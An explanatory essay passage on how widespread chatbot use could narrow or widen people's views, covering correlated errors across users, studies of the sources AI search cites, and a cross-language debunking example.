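Views could narrow even if no model trained on AI-written text, because millions of people consult the same few chatbots. Suppose five friends each look up a yes-or-no question in a different source, and each source is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The majority answer will be right about 94% of the time. If they all ask one chatbot that is right 90% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, the majority answer will be right only 90% of the time. The group does worse even though each friend has a more accurate source, because they all make the same mistakes and can't correct one another.

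Separate sources have less of this advantage if they share errors, as newspapers do when they print the same agency report. The advantage is also smaller if the chatbot's errors are guesses that differ from friend to friend, because the friends can notice the mismatch.

Evidence also suggests that chatbots widen the range of sources behind an answer. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems compared Google's ordinary results with four AI search systems on more than 4,600 queries, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search*. The AI systems used a much wider selection of sources, including pages far down in Google's results, as Tom's Guide's *Chatbots vs Google* reports. Xu and colleagues similarly found that 29.8% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same search.

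Citing more websites doesn't necessarily mean presenting more views, since fifty sites can repeat one opinion. Because people seldom open the links, what they learn depends mainly on how much of the sources' disagreement the summary includes. Counting cited sites can't measure that. A better experiment would give people a question on which informed people disagree, let them use either a chatbot or ordinary search, and compare how many distinct positions each group could describe afterwards and how similar its members' conclusions were.

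Chatbots have a clearer advantage when the best source is in a language the user can't read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that the only existing debunking of some conspiracy theories was in Turkish, and that the chatbot found it and summarized it in English. An English speaker using ordinary search would probably have missed it. But the research on state media suggests that a chatbot's answer may also depend on the language of the question, so an English speaker and a Turkish speaker with access to the same pages could form different impressions of them.
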